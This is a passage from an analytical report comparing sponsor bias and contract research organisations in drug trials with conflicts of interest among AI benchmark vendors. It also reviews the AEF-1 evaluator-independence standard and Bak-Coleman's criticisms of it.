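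Sponsorship increased a drug's reported effectiveness by an estimated 0.17 standard deviations. The average advantage over the weakest arm was 0.35 standard deviations, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% more effective. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the best in its trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39%.

This is closer to a causal estimate than the Cochrane figure because the drug's real quality largely cancels out. The effect cannot come from companies funding only their best drugs or always picking weak competitors. Oostrom found that companies do both, so simpler comparisons mix these choices with the effect of sponsorship on a given match-up.

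Funding was still not random. Companies tend to test a drug early in its life, and a drug that won approval partly through lucky results will look worse in later trials, whoever pays for them. Adjusting for the time since approval lowered the effect to 0.14, so this kind of luck probably explains only a small part of the effect. The effect was larger when the comparison involved only industry-funded trials (83% of the average advantage) than when it compared industry-funded trials with government or academic ones (39%). We would expect this if funding were the cause, because two competing companies would bias results in opposite directions, while a university has no reason to favour either drug.

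The finding comes mostly from antidepressant trials. There were too few antipsychotic trials to show a clear effect by themselves. Psychiatric trials also depend on an observer's rating of the patient, which may leave more room for influence than a blood test or a death count.

### Newer evidence from other fields

Later studies mostly agree that industry trials have favourable results, but they disagree about how much of this is bias. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) examined 409 industry-funded trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funding. These percentages are probably higher than for trials in general, because the sample came from the most cited trials in medicine and doctors may be more likely to cite successful trials.

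*Sponsorship Bias in Clinical Trials in the Dental Application of Probiotics* (2022) compared 23 trials at risk of sponsorship bias with 25 others. The treatment effect was on average 0.6 standard deviations larger in the trials at risk. That difference is more than three times Oostrom's estimate, but it comes from far fewer trials and the paper did not match products.

*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a 2023 analysis of heart and circulation trials, found nothing similar. The ratio of effects in industry-funded trials to those in other trials was 1.01, where 1 means no difference. However, industry had funded 88% of the trials, leaving too few others for a precise comparison. Researchers studying AI rankings face the same difficulty, because most leading developers buy from at least one firm that both supplies training data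 and grades models.

Ahn and colleagues (2017), in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, examined 195 drug studies published in 2013. After adjusting for other factors, they found no link between industry funding and favourable results. According to Applied Clinical Trials, Lundh suggested this was because the study grouped company-run trials with independent academic trials that had received some company money. If Lundh is right, a company's control over a trial matters more than its funding.

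### How bias enters without fraud

A sponsor can make its drug look better in a trial by choosing what to compare it with. Merck ran a trial to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than naproxen, an older drug known to irritate the stomach. Merck's chief scientist described the trial as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant", according to a newspaper report that Oostrom cites. The result could be accurate and still add little to what doctors already knew.

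The dose of the competing drug matters too. By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that the antipsychotic risperidone worked best at 4–8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without helping more. Heres and colleagues found that risperidone's own maker had used 2–6 mg in some trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses. Some trials allowed up to 12 mg, and one trial comparing it with ziprasidone excluded the 4 mg dose. Patients on too much risperidone would probably have more side effects, which would make the other drug look better.

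Trials measure many outcomes, but a short abstract can report only a few. In a trial comparing quetiapine with risperidone, the abstract detailed a significant difference in movement problems that favoured the sponsor's drug. It mentioned the side effects that counted against that drug, but didn't state whether those differences were significant.

Analysts can also set an easy standard for success. In a non-inferiority trial, a company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than an established one, so it has to define "much worse". Heres and colleagues criticised two ziprasidone trials that set the limit at just over 60% of the competitor's effect. If the established drug lowers a symptom score by 20 points, a 60% limit means the new drug passes when the trial can rule out an improvement of less than 12 points. A drug that is a third less effective could pass as equivalent in a large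 enough trial.

Heres and colleagues stressed that they had not proved that any of these choices changed a result. They also said that most of the problems were subtle and did not look like attempts to mislead. Oostrom's data suggest that some of the choices matter less than one might think, at least for psychiatric drugs. The sponsorship effect was almost unchanged after controlling for dose and several patient characteristics, and the trial features in the data explained only about 4% of it, with a wide margin of error. But the data left out some of the sponsor's choices, such as how fast doctors raise the dose and how closely they monitor patients.

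Selective publication seems to contribute most to sponsor bias. Oostrom found that trials of sponsored drugs were much more likely to reach a journal if their results were strong, and that this link was weaker for drugs without a sponsor. Published results can be misleading as a group even if each one is accurate, as when a developer enters ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score.

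Oostrom estimated how much of the sponsorship effect came from leaving out unpublished trials by adding them back in. Counting each of the 77 known unpublished trials once reduced the effect by 20%. There were probably many more, because only 23% of a set of 163 registered antidepressant trials had results in Oostrom's data. Counting each known unpublished trial four times reduced the effect by about half. Assuming that there were four times as many trials as in the entire data set, and that the missing ones resembled the known unpublished trials, reduced it by about 90%. These calculations are rough and have large errors, though the effect was also smaller among trials registered in advance.

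This also helps explain why reviewers found so little with the Cochrane checklist. They can look for missing outcomes in a paper, but they cannot assess a trial whose results they have never seen.

### Whether outsourcing adds a bias of its own

Sponsor bias does not show that contract research organizations (CROs) are biased. A drug maker could test its drug against a weak competitor or bury a bad result whether its own staff or a CRO ran the trial. To measure the effect of outsourcing, researchers would need to compare similar trials by the same sponsors, some run by CROs and some in-house.

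Very few studies have tested whether trials run by contract research organizations (CROs) have the same biases as other industry trials. Lenzer wrote in 2008 that "little is known" about this, and more recent research on outsourcing has tended to look at speed and cost. A simple comparison would also be misleading. Applied Clinical Trials reports that sponsors outsource trials that span more than eight countries more often than smaller ones, and large international trials differ from small ones in many other ways.

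The closest evidence concerns clinics that earn their income from commercial trials. *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* reports results for balovaptan, an experimental drug, on a scale of everyday social and communication skills. In one trial, people at private clinics improved less on the drug (4.6 points) than on the placebo (7.4 points). People at academic centres improved slightly more on the drug (3.2 points) than on the placebo (2.5 points), but there were only 34 of them.

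A strong placebo response hurts the sponsor because it makes any benefit from the drug harder to detect. *Predictors of placebo response in three large clinical trials* suggests that private clinics may recruit more through advertisements, which raise patients' hopes. Commercial dependence can evidently make a trial worse without biasing its results in the sponsor's favor. However, these results compare clinics, and a CRO may have managed both the private clinics and the others.

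CROs argue that they are more neutral than their clients. *Clinical trials integrity*, written from the industry's point of view, states that CROs have no interest in a trial's outcome and that clients judge them on data quality and how closely they follow the plan. Kevin Schulman of the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic CRO, told Lenzer that such organisations are also independent because no single client supports them.

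Lenzer's main objection is that a contract research organisation (CRO) needs repeat business. Quintiles, then the largest commercial CRO, advertised that it could "help customers prove the value of their products". The company replied that Lenzer had taken the phrase out of context and that clients wanted objective data. A CRO can resist a client, but it may be sued for doing so. Duke once published an unfavourable result against a sponsor's wishes, and the sponsor sued.

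Another Duke trial is more relevant to dual-role firms because Duke's client, Eli Lilly, did not pay for it. The 2004 study found that Lilly's drug Prozac, combined with talking therapy, helped depressed adolescents. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded it, and news reports called it independent. But Lilly supplied the pills free and had several other research contracts with Duke, and the lead researcher and five co-authors had received money from the company.

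The adolescents in two of the four arms knew whether they were taking Prozac, and part of the case for the drug rested on those arms. Those who knew they were taking it did better than those who knew they were not, which could partly be a placebo effect. In the blinded arms, Prozac did no better than the placebo on a key depression scale. A senior official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called the design "bizarre". Lenzer acknowledged that nobody can know whether Lilly's money affected the design. Readers of a vendor's free ranking face a similar uncertainty, because the developers may spend large sums with the firm that publishes it, even though they do not pay for the ranking.

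### CROs that earned money from a drug's success

Some CROs have taken a financial interest in drugs in addition to charging fees. Boggs (2011), in *NewCo News*, describes CROs forming partnerships with biotechnology companies or buying shares in them. PPD, a large American CRO, went further in 2003 by agreeing to buy the patents on dapoxetine, a drug for premature ejaculation, from Eli Lilly for $65 million, according to The Pink Sheet's *Lilly cashes out on dapoxetine* (2003). Johnson & Johnson was already testing the drug in Phase III, and PPD stood to receive royalties and other payments if it succeeded.

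Outsourcing-Pharma's *PPD profits jump as global clinical trials biz booms* (2006) describes two payment arrangements at PPD. One depended on FDA approval of dapoxetine, so PPD stood to gain if the trials went well, and it missed an expected payment when the FDA did not approve the drug. In the same period, the Japanese company Takeda paid PPD $15 million when the twentieth patient took a dose in a Phase III trial of a diabetes drug. That payment depended only on the trial making progress, although PPD could earn up to $33 million more after the drug's launch.

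These interests would have created a serious conflict if PPD had also run the trials, but public reports do not establish that it did. PPD later moved its drug partnerships into a separate public company to concentrate on its CRO work. It gave the new company $100 million in cash and its rights to payments from dapoxetine and a Takeda diabetes drug, according to BioCentury's *PPD dermatology, metabolic, genitourinary news*.

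### Fraud at contract laboratories and trial sites

The best-known failures in contract testing involved false data, not subtle bias. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories tested drugs, pesticides and other chemicals on animals for American manufacturers, who used its reports to show regulators that their products were safe. Federal inspectors uncovered fabricated results in the 1970s, and in 1983 a jury convicted three of the laboratory's former officials of fraud.

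The drug maker Aventis hired a contractor, PPD, to monitor a trial of the antibiotic Ketek in about 24,000 patients. The doctor who had enrolled the most patients later went to prison for fraud. A former PPD employee told Congress that PPD had noticed signs of the fraud and that Aventis knew about the concerns. By this account, PPD found the problem, but Aventis decided what to do about it. Aventis's successor denied knowingly giving the FDA false data.

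A more recent European case involved Synapse Labs, a contract research organization in Pune, India, that tested whether generic medicines reach the bloodstream as the originals do. Inspectors found serious problems with its data, and in March 2024 the European Medicines Agency confirmed its advice to suspend many of the medicines that relied on that data. One contractor's failures affected hundreds of products from many companies. A benchmark firm that grades every leading model could spread an error just as widely.

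These cases don't show how often CROs commit or overlook fraud, because investigators discover only some of it, and trials run by drug makers have had scandals too.

### Where the comparison with AI grading breaks down

A contract research organization (CRO) usually tests a product it did not help make, while a dual-role firm may have supplied some of the tasks and answers a model learned from. Even if PPD had run the dapoxetine trials, it could not have changed the drug's chemistry to suit the rating scale, whereas a developer can train a model on tasks that resemble a vendor's test. Drug trials have no close equivalent to leaked questions, practice with a test's format, or shared preferences about what makes a good answer, so the medical evidence is of little use for estimating the size of those effects.

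Drug trials and AI rankings are also funded differently. A drug's sponsor pays for the trial, often helps to design it and usually controls the data. A vendor that runs a public ranking chooses the tasks and decides what to publish, and a developer's influence comes from buying the vendor's training data. Many of those developers compete with each other, whereas a drug trial often has one sponsor and a clear rival. Oostrom's 49% and Cochrane's 1.27 are therefore not estimates of the bias in AI rankings, which could be larger, smaller or absent.

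Researchers could copy Oostrom's method by comparing the same two models on tests from firms with different commercial ties, much like the vendor effect calculation. This would be far cheaper than in medicine, because an outsider can rerun a public benchmark without spending $35 million or waiting years for patients to recover. But Oostrom could sort 1,215 treatment arms by sponsor because most published trials state who paid for them, while Scale, Mercor and Surge name some of their customers but do not publish which training data each developer bought or when.

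## What medical regulators required and whether it worked

Medical regulators let drug makers choose and pay the firms that run their trials. Financial regulators have banned some combinations of services, but the medical rules cover who checks the work, who is responsible for it, which payments companies must disclose and which results they must publish. Few of these rules have been tested well enough to show whether they reduce bias. The strongest evidence is about registering trials before their results are known.

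The FDA also has the power to enforce the rules, because a company needs its permission to sell a drug. *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a sponsor to submit its plan before testing a new drug on people. The FDA can end a Phase II or III programme if the plan is not a reasonable scientific test of the drug. The FDA and the sponsor can also meet before Phase III to agree on the design of the trials, and the FDA keeps minutes of the agreement. A business that reads an AI ranking has no such power over the firm that publishes it.

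### A separate quality unit inside the laboratory

The FDA wrote its Good Laboratory Practice rules after inspections in the mid-1970s found some safety studies so badly run that it could not rely on them. *Regulation of animal care and research* lists omitted data and poorly monitored contract studies among the problems. Industrial Bio-Test, the laboratory in the 1983 fraud case, had carried out about 22,000 toxicology studies, 35–40% of all those done in private American laboratories (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023, *“Ashamed” to Put His Name to It*). Clients could also influence its wording. A 1975 draft report described a Monsanto chemical as "slightly tumorigenic", and the laboratory changed this to "does not appear to be carcinogenic" at a Monsanto manager's request.

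The FDA published the rules in December 1978. They cover laboratory and animal studies, not human trials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2016) requires every laboratory to have a quality assurance unit that is "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry out the study. The unit inspects the work in progress and reports serious problems to management immediately. It then compares the final report with the raw data and signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections.

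The quality assurance unit is independent of the study but not of the laboratory, which may itself belong to the drug maker. FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) explains that an employee who works on one study can check another. But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 2014), which has similar rules, advised that a unit employed by the study director is not independent, even if the laboratory puts an outside management company between them during the study.

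The FDA enforces the rules by inspecting laboratories, and it disregards a study if the laboratory refuses to let inspectors in. However, inspectors have no general right to see the quality unit's notes on the problems it found. This limit presumably encourages staff to write problems down, but it also hides them from the regulator. The FDA can disqualify a laboratory that broke the rules if the breach undermined its studies and milder measures would probably not work. It then disregards any study the laboratory begins afterwards, and may presume earlier ones unacceptable until the drug maker shows otherwise.

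By late 1982, the FDA had evaluated reports from 710 inspections. About 72% showed few or no substantial departures from the rules, 23% showed minor to significant ones that laboratories could correct voluntarily, and 4% showed major ones. The agency considered this a success and proposed to relax some requirements. But it had no comparable figures from before the rules, and it had come to believe that the serious problems of the 1970s were exceptional even then. The inspections also measured compliance, not bias. Rosner and Markowitz argue that the conflict between companies' interests and public health remained.

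The nearest equivalent in AI evaluation would be a team inside the vendor that checks every published score against the models' raw answers and has no part in writing the test, running the models or selling data. Such a team could catch mistakes and invented scores, but it would miss tasks that had leaked or closely resembled training data unless it could also see what training data the firm had sold.

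### Responsibility for outsourced work

When a drug maker (the sponsor) hires a CRO, each may assume that the other is dealing with a problem. US regulations therefore require the sponsor to put any transfer of duties to the CRO in writing. The sponsor can transfer all of its duties, but if it transfers only some, it must list them, and it keeps any that are not on the list. For example, if a contract covers recruiting patients and monitoring clinics but does not mention reporting dangerous side effects to the FDA, the sponsor must report them. A CRO that fails to carry out a duty it has taken on faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor would.

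The sponsor also has to give the FDA the CRO's name and a list of the transferred duties, according to FDA's *New drug antibiotic and biologic drug product regulations part 4*. A general statement is enough if the sponsor has transferred all its duties. An FDA official quoted in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Sponsors and CROs both have key role in quality; FDA* (2011) said sponsors ran into problems when the transfer was unclear.

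The regulation is not meant to make the CRO independent. A CRO takes over some of the sponsor's duties, so it is legally closer to a stand-in for the sponsor than to a neutral judge of the drug.

An international guideline, ICH E6(R3), focuses more on the sponsor. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry bodies, finalised it in January 2025. Under the guideline, a sponsor can hand work to outside firms but keeps ultimate responsibility for it, and must oversee important work that those firms subcontract. National and regional regulators decide how to apply the guideline.

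Nobody appears to have measured whether either rule makes trial results less biased. Clear responsibility should reduce neglect, but it probably does little about sponsor bias, because the sponsor gains from a favourable result.

An AI vendor could publish each score with a similar list of who wrote the tasks, ran the model, chose its settings and marked the answers. A developer that cites the score when releasing a model would still be responsible for relying on it.

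### Disclosure of investigators' financial interests

A doctor who runs a trial may own shares in the drug's maker or earn a royalty if the drug succeeds. Since February 1999, a company applying to sell a drug has had to disclose such interests to the FDA. The rule does not prohibit these interests, as Sall (2000) points out in *Complying With FDA's Financial Disclosure Regulation*.

eCFR's *Financial Disclosure by Clinical Investigators* (1998) requires the company either to certify that an investigator has none of these interests or to disclose the details:

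| Interest | When the company must disclose it |
|---|---|
| Pay that depends on the trial's outcome | Always |
| A patent or other stake in the product | Always |
| Shares in the sponsor | Any stake in a private company, or more than $50,000 in a public one |
| Other payments from the sponsor | More than $25,000, not counting the cost of running trials |

The last two rows cover the study period and the following year. The FDA originally proposed a $5,000 payment threshold, according to The Gray Sheet's *Clinical investigator financial disclosure final rule sets $25,000 payment, $50,000 equity threshold*.

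The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this information. If a financial interest raises serious doubts about the data, the agency can audit them, ask for new analyses or further independent studies, or disregard the study. It also considers the trial's design, since blinding or having someone else measure the outcome may protect against bias well enough.

The rule covers only people who directly treat or assess patients, along with their spouses and dependent children. A CRO that designs a trial and analyses its data does not have to disclose that it hopes for more work from the same sponsor. The trial fee is also exempt from disclosure, however large it is.

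An equivalent rule for AI would fit dual-role firms better than the original fits CROs. It would exclude the fee for grading a model but count what the developer pays for training data. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, so an order would exceed the $25,000 threshold with more than 125 tasks at the lowest price or more than 12 at the highest. But a literal copy would miss Meta's stake in Scale, because the medical rule covers a tester's stake in the product's maker, not the maker's stake in the tester.

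### Whether disclosure corrects bias

Readers do react to disclosure, but not always in a useful way. In a 2012 experiment that Oostrom cites, Kesselheim and colleagues gave American doctors summaries of invented drug trials and randomly varied the stated funder. The doctors trusted trials less when they were labeled as industry-funded, whether the trials were rigorous or weak. Some loss of trust is reasonable, since even careful industry-funded trials can be biased, but a doctor cannot tell from a funding label how much less to trust a particular trial.

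Oostrom roughly estimates that if everyone discounted sponsored results by the right amount, approvals of psychiatric drugs would fall by about 10% and prescriptions by 8–18%. If doctors and regulators already make the right adjustment, changing who pays for trials would not affect approvals or prescriptions.

Disclosure can also change how the person with the conflict behaves. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when their incentive was disclosed. The guessers allowed for some of the exaggeration but not enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure.

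*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found more encouraging results. When advisers could decline a conflicting payment, more of them did so if they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. These were laboratory games, so they do not show how a drug company or data vendor would behave, but they suggest that disclosure works better when a firm can avoid the conflict. For example, a vendor could stop selling training tasks that resemble its own benchmark so that it has none to disclose.

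Disclosure helps little when everyone discloses the same thing. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 25 heart and circulation trials published from 2000 onwards. In every report with a disclosure section, at least one author had a consulting relationship with industry. An AI vendor's disclosure would be equally unhelpful if it listed only "a commercial relationship" with most leading developers and not what each had bought.

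### Registration and results reporting

Registration is meant to solve two problems. A company can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished, and researchers can measure many outcomes and then present the best one as the aim of the trial. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The probability of at least one false positive is

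1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

A company that chose its main outcome after the trial could therefore report success in four out of ten such trials. Registration requires researchers to publicly record a trial and its main outcome in advance, so readers can notice if the results are never published or the outcome changes.

Leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials when the law still required little. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to publish a trial that began on or after 1 July 2005 unless researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. For trials already under way, researchers had until 13 September to register, and had to do so before submitting a paper. Journals could apply this sanction easily, and it mattered to companies that wanted published results to show to doctors.

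Congress passed a broader requirement in 2007, and sponsors had to comply with the detailed regulation from 18 April 2017. Sponsors must register the trials it covers within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, which is slightly later than the journals allow. They usually have to report results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry, within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. If a sponsor ignores a notice for more than 30 days, it can be fined $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation.

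### Results before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, on ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing the results.

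This before-and-after comparison cannot separate registration from anything else that changed around 2000, because registration and publication date coincide exactly in the sample. New heart drugs may have become less effective, for example, or the usual treatment given to both groups may have improved. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out the possibility that later trials compared new drugs with stronger competitors, since about 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

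Their best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome at the end of the trial, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes.

The trials' start dates weaken the case that registration worked. In Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Most of these researchers probably could not have registered there before they began, although registering later may still have discouraged them from switching outcomes. These were also mainly government trials, so they provide little evidence about sponsor bias.

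Oostrom's estimates are directly relevant to sponsor bias. The table shows how many standard deviations better a psychiatric drug did when its maker was involved.

| Trials | Estimated sponsorship effect |
|---|---|
| Published up to 2005 | 0.22 |
| Published after 2005 | 0.07 |
| Not registered in advance | 0.19 |
| Registered in advance | 0.00 |

The first two rows are another before-and-after comparison. The effect fell by about 70%, but the fall was gradual, and attitudes to transparency were changing at the same time. In the last two rows, the registered trials also came about ten years later than the others. The estimated difference between the two groups is 0.19, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.39, so the estimate of zero for registered trials is uncertain. Registration probably reduced sponsor bias, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

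Another sign comes from *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), which studied drug trials conducted before approval. Among trials not registered in advance, suspiciously many results were just strong enough to count as statistically significant. Registered trials did not show this pattern. This comparison does not rely on dates, but more careful sponsors may also have been more likely to register, which could explain the difference.

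### Missing results and unused fines

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that sponsors' compliance with the duty to report trial results was poor and not improving (*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, 2020). Sponsors had reported only 41% of trials on time (Cardiac Interventions Today, *Study shows more than half of United States clinical trials fail*, 2020), or 64% with late reports included (InSight+, *Reporting trial results non compliance goes unpunished*).

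Trials sponsored by drug companies were more likely to have results on time than those sponsored by universities, hospitals and governments, and trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely. A financial interest in the outcome therefore does not explain most of the missing reports. Companies may do better because they have more staff who deal with regulations.

DeVito and colleagues think weak enforcement was probably the main reason. According to Oostrom, the government had imposed no fines by 2020. The FDA issued its first public notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law.

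An AI evaluator could register the exact model, test version, settings, number of attempts, judge model and scoring rule before running a test, then publish every result. Readers would then see the versions a developer tested but did not promote.

A register would be easier to cheat in AI than in medicine, because a developer can quickly run a public benchmark without telling anyone and register only the attempt it likes. For a secret test, an outside body could hold the questions and release them only after the developer registers. Even then, the register would not show whether the model had been trained on similar tasks.

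### Independent data monitoring committees

Someone has to check a trial's results while it is still running, in case the drug is killing patients or works so well that withholding it would be wrong. If the sponsor does this, it may be tempted to stop the trial when the results happen to favor the drug. Testing a useless drug at five equally spaced points in a trial, with the usual 5% threshold each time, raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 14%.

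In many large trials, a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and statisticians sees the interim results instead. It uses stricter thresholds, usually set in advance, and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The FDA requires such a committee for emergency research on patients who cannot consent. In other cases the agency mostly recommends one, particularly where patients may die or suffer serious harm.

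The sponsor usually appoints and pays the committee's members and makes the final decision. A committee can therefore limit what the sponsor knows during the trial, but it has little control over the choice of comparison drug or how the sponsor presents the results. The committee's effect on sponsor bias is hard to measure because trials with a committee tend to be larger and riskier than those without one.

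A similar panel for a benchmark could keep secret tasks and early scores away from the vendor's sales staff and customers. It could also decide whether to correct a rubric or retire a question before learning which models would gain from the change.

### Inspections and debarment

Inspectors can examine laboratories, trial sites, sponsors and contract research organizations, and compare reported results with the original records. This can expose invented patients or missing data, as it did at Industrial Bio-Test. It is less useful when a sponsor honestly records the results of a trial that compares its drug with a weak competitor.

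The US can also ban people from the drug industry under the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, which Congress passed in 1992 after generic drug companies bribed FDA staff and submitted false data. If a person is convicted of a serious crime connected with developing or approving a drug, the FDA must permanently bar them from working for drug companies. A company applying for drug approval must certify that it did not use a barred person's services for the application.

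These penalties can take years. At Industrial Bio-Test, seven years passed between the FDA's discovery of inconsistent data in 1976 and the convictions. Regulators had meanwhile approved products based on false data. The EPA reported that many pesticides needed lengthy retesting. Monsanto was still citing the laboratory's studies in its safety documents in 1985, according to Rosner and Markowitz.

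An inspector of AI rankings would need the right to rerun tests and to compare a vendor's secret questions with the training tasks it had delivered to customers. Buyers, other ranking sites and developers could impose the equivalent of disqualification by no longer using scores from a vendor that falsified results or refused an inspection.

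## What current rules for AI evaluators require

Rules for AI evaluators are new, and most are voluntary. In a hypothetical case, a data vendor earns $100 million a year, including $30 million from one developer for training tasks. That developer then pays the vendor $200,000 to grade its new model. The data contract is worth 150 times the grading fee, so a rule that covers only the fee would miss nearly all the money the developer pays the vendor. A useful rule would either bar the vendor from grading the model or require it to disclose the contract to readers.

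Most of the rules were designed for safety tests that an outsider runs with the developer's cooperation. They generally do not cover a public ranking of models on legal or office work unless the firm that publishes it chooses to follow them.

### What AEF-1 covers

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. The non-profit Transluce founded the network and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists seven other founding members, including METR, the research institute RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions. Scale, Mercor and Surge were not among the founders. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification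 Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce and Charles Foster of METR as co-authors of AEF-1, so evaluators helped write the standard for their own independence.

Part of AEF-1 concerns an evaluator's freedom to do the work properly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for this as sufficient access to the model, computing power and time, plus autonomy over the scope, methods and presentation of results. At a minimum, the evaluator must be able to send the model open-ended questions, and ideally it can also examine the model's internal workings.

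A dual-role firm that runs its own benchmark could meet most of these conditions easily and still sell developers similar tasks to train on.

AEF-1's clauses on control and conflicts of interest are more relevant. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes several of them in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Clause 2.2 requires that the system provider, the company whose model is under test, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator."

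The invented vendor would probably pass, because a customer that supplies 30% of a firm's income has influence over it but can't normally appoint its directors or set its budget. Scale is a harder case when it grades Meta's models. Scale could reasonably say that Meta does not control it, because Meta's stake is non-voting. A critic could reply that a large customer with nearly half the shares has financial control even without voting rights.

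Clause 2.4 is broader: "The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation." A $30 million data contract with the developer is surely relevant, so the vendor would have to disclose it. The accompanying checklist is less likely to reveal the contract. One question is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The vendor could truthfully answer no because its lawyers and engineers work for the vendor, even if the same lawyers had written tasks for the developer the month before.

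Bak-Coleman reads clause 2.4(3), which covers shareholdings, as requiring an evaluator to disclose a stake held in it by a competitor of the company under test. On that reading, if Scale followed AEF-1, it would have to disclose Meta's stake when it graded a Claude or GPT model as well as when it graded Muse. Several of Scale's benchmark pages don't mention the stake.

AEF-1 would require the vendor to disclose its data contract but would not stop the vendor from grading the model. As with medical disclosures, readers would learn little unless the vendor also said what data the developer had bought and when.

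### Bak-Coleman's objections

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 has too many gaps to establish independence. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, although medicine and other fields have dealt with conflicts of interest for decades.

The staff question covers only current jobs, so it leaves out an evaluator who left the developer last month, recently finished consulting for it, or is waiting for a job offer. Bak-Coleman gives an example of each. A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist did not show the earlier job. A former consultant to OpenAI co-wrote a Transluce report that covered GPT-4o. One of METR's evaluators at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company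 during the assessment, and METR's checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosure section of METR's own report for the job talks, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required.

Scientific journals usually look further back. PNAS counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. A similar period would matter even more for a data vendor than for an employee, because a model keeps what it learned from old training tasks. A vendor that made its last delivery in October could say in December that it had no current contract with the developer, even though the developer's newest model had trained on everything the vendor delivered. Under a 48-month rule, a vendor that published a score in December 2026 would also list its sales since December 2022.

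Another gap is that a competitor may control the evaluator. Clause 2.2 bars the company under test from doing so, but it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, provided the evaluator disclosed any shareholding. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with two American heart associations' rules for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

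Bak-Coleman also invents a case to show how several weak ties can add up. A man co-founds an AI company with his sister, and their father considers investing. The man gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is assessing the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. That is a fair criticism of the checklist, but clause 2.4 requires disclosure of potential conflicts in general, and an honest evaluator would surely disclose his sister's job offer.

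The most difficult objection to answer is that an evaluator may soften a report because it wants the developer to invite it back, and no clause about the current evaluation can remove that incentive. Adan and colleagues describe a similar pressure on researchers who depend on technology companies for computing power or access to models. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed a test but did not control the resources needed to run it never had more than partial independence. A data vendor may need less help from the developer to run its test, but it risks losing future orders.

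An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), examines the Forum's members rather than its rules. It traces how wealthy investors in AI companies also fund charities, how those charities support evaluators, and how staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the groups that assessed those companies. After the essay came out on 28 November, people involved in the Forum's work contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to AEF-1, which led to the second essay on 3 December.

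Bak-Coleman documents connections without trying to show that any of them changed a finding. The concern is whether the public can trust evaluators with such ties. Others have raised the same concern about ties to effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to it. The movement's donors might prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones, so it is not obvious which way their money would bias an evaluator. The likely bias from a developer's data contract is clearer, and the developer pays the vendor directly rather than through a charity.

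### METR's test for conflicts

METR has its own conflict-of-interest policy, and Bak-Coleman quotes its central test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and what the people concerned did on the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

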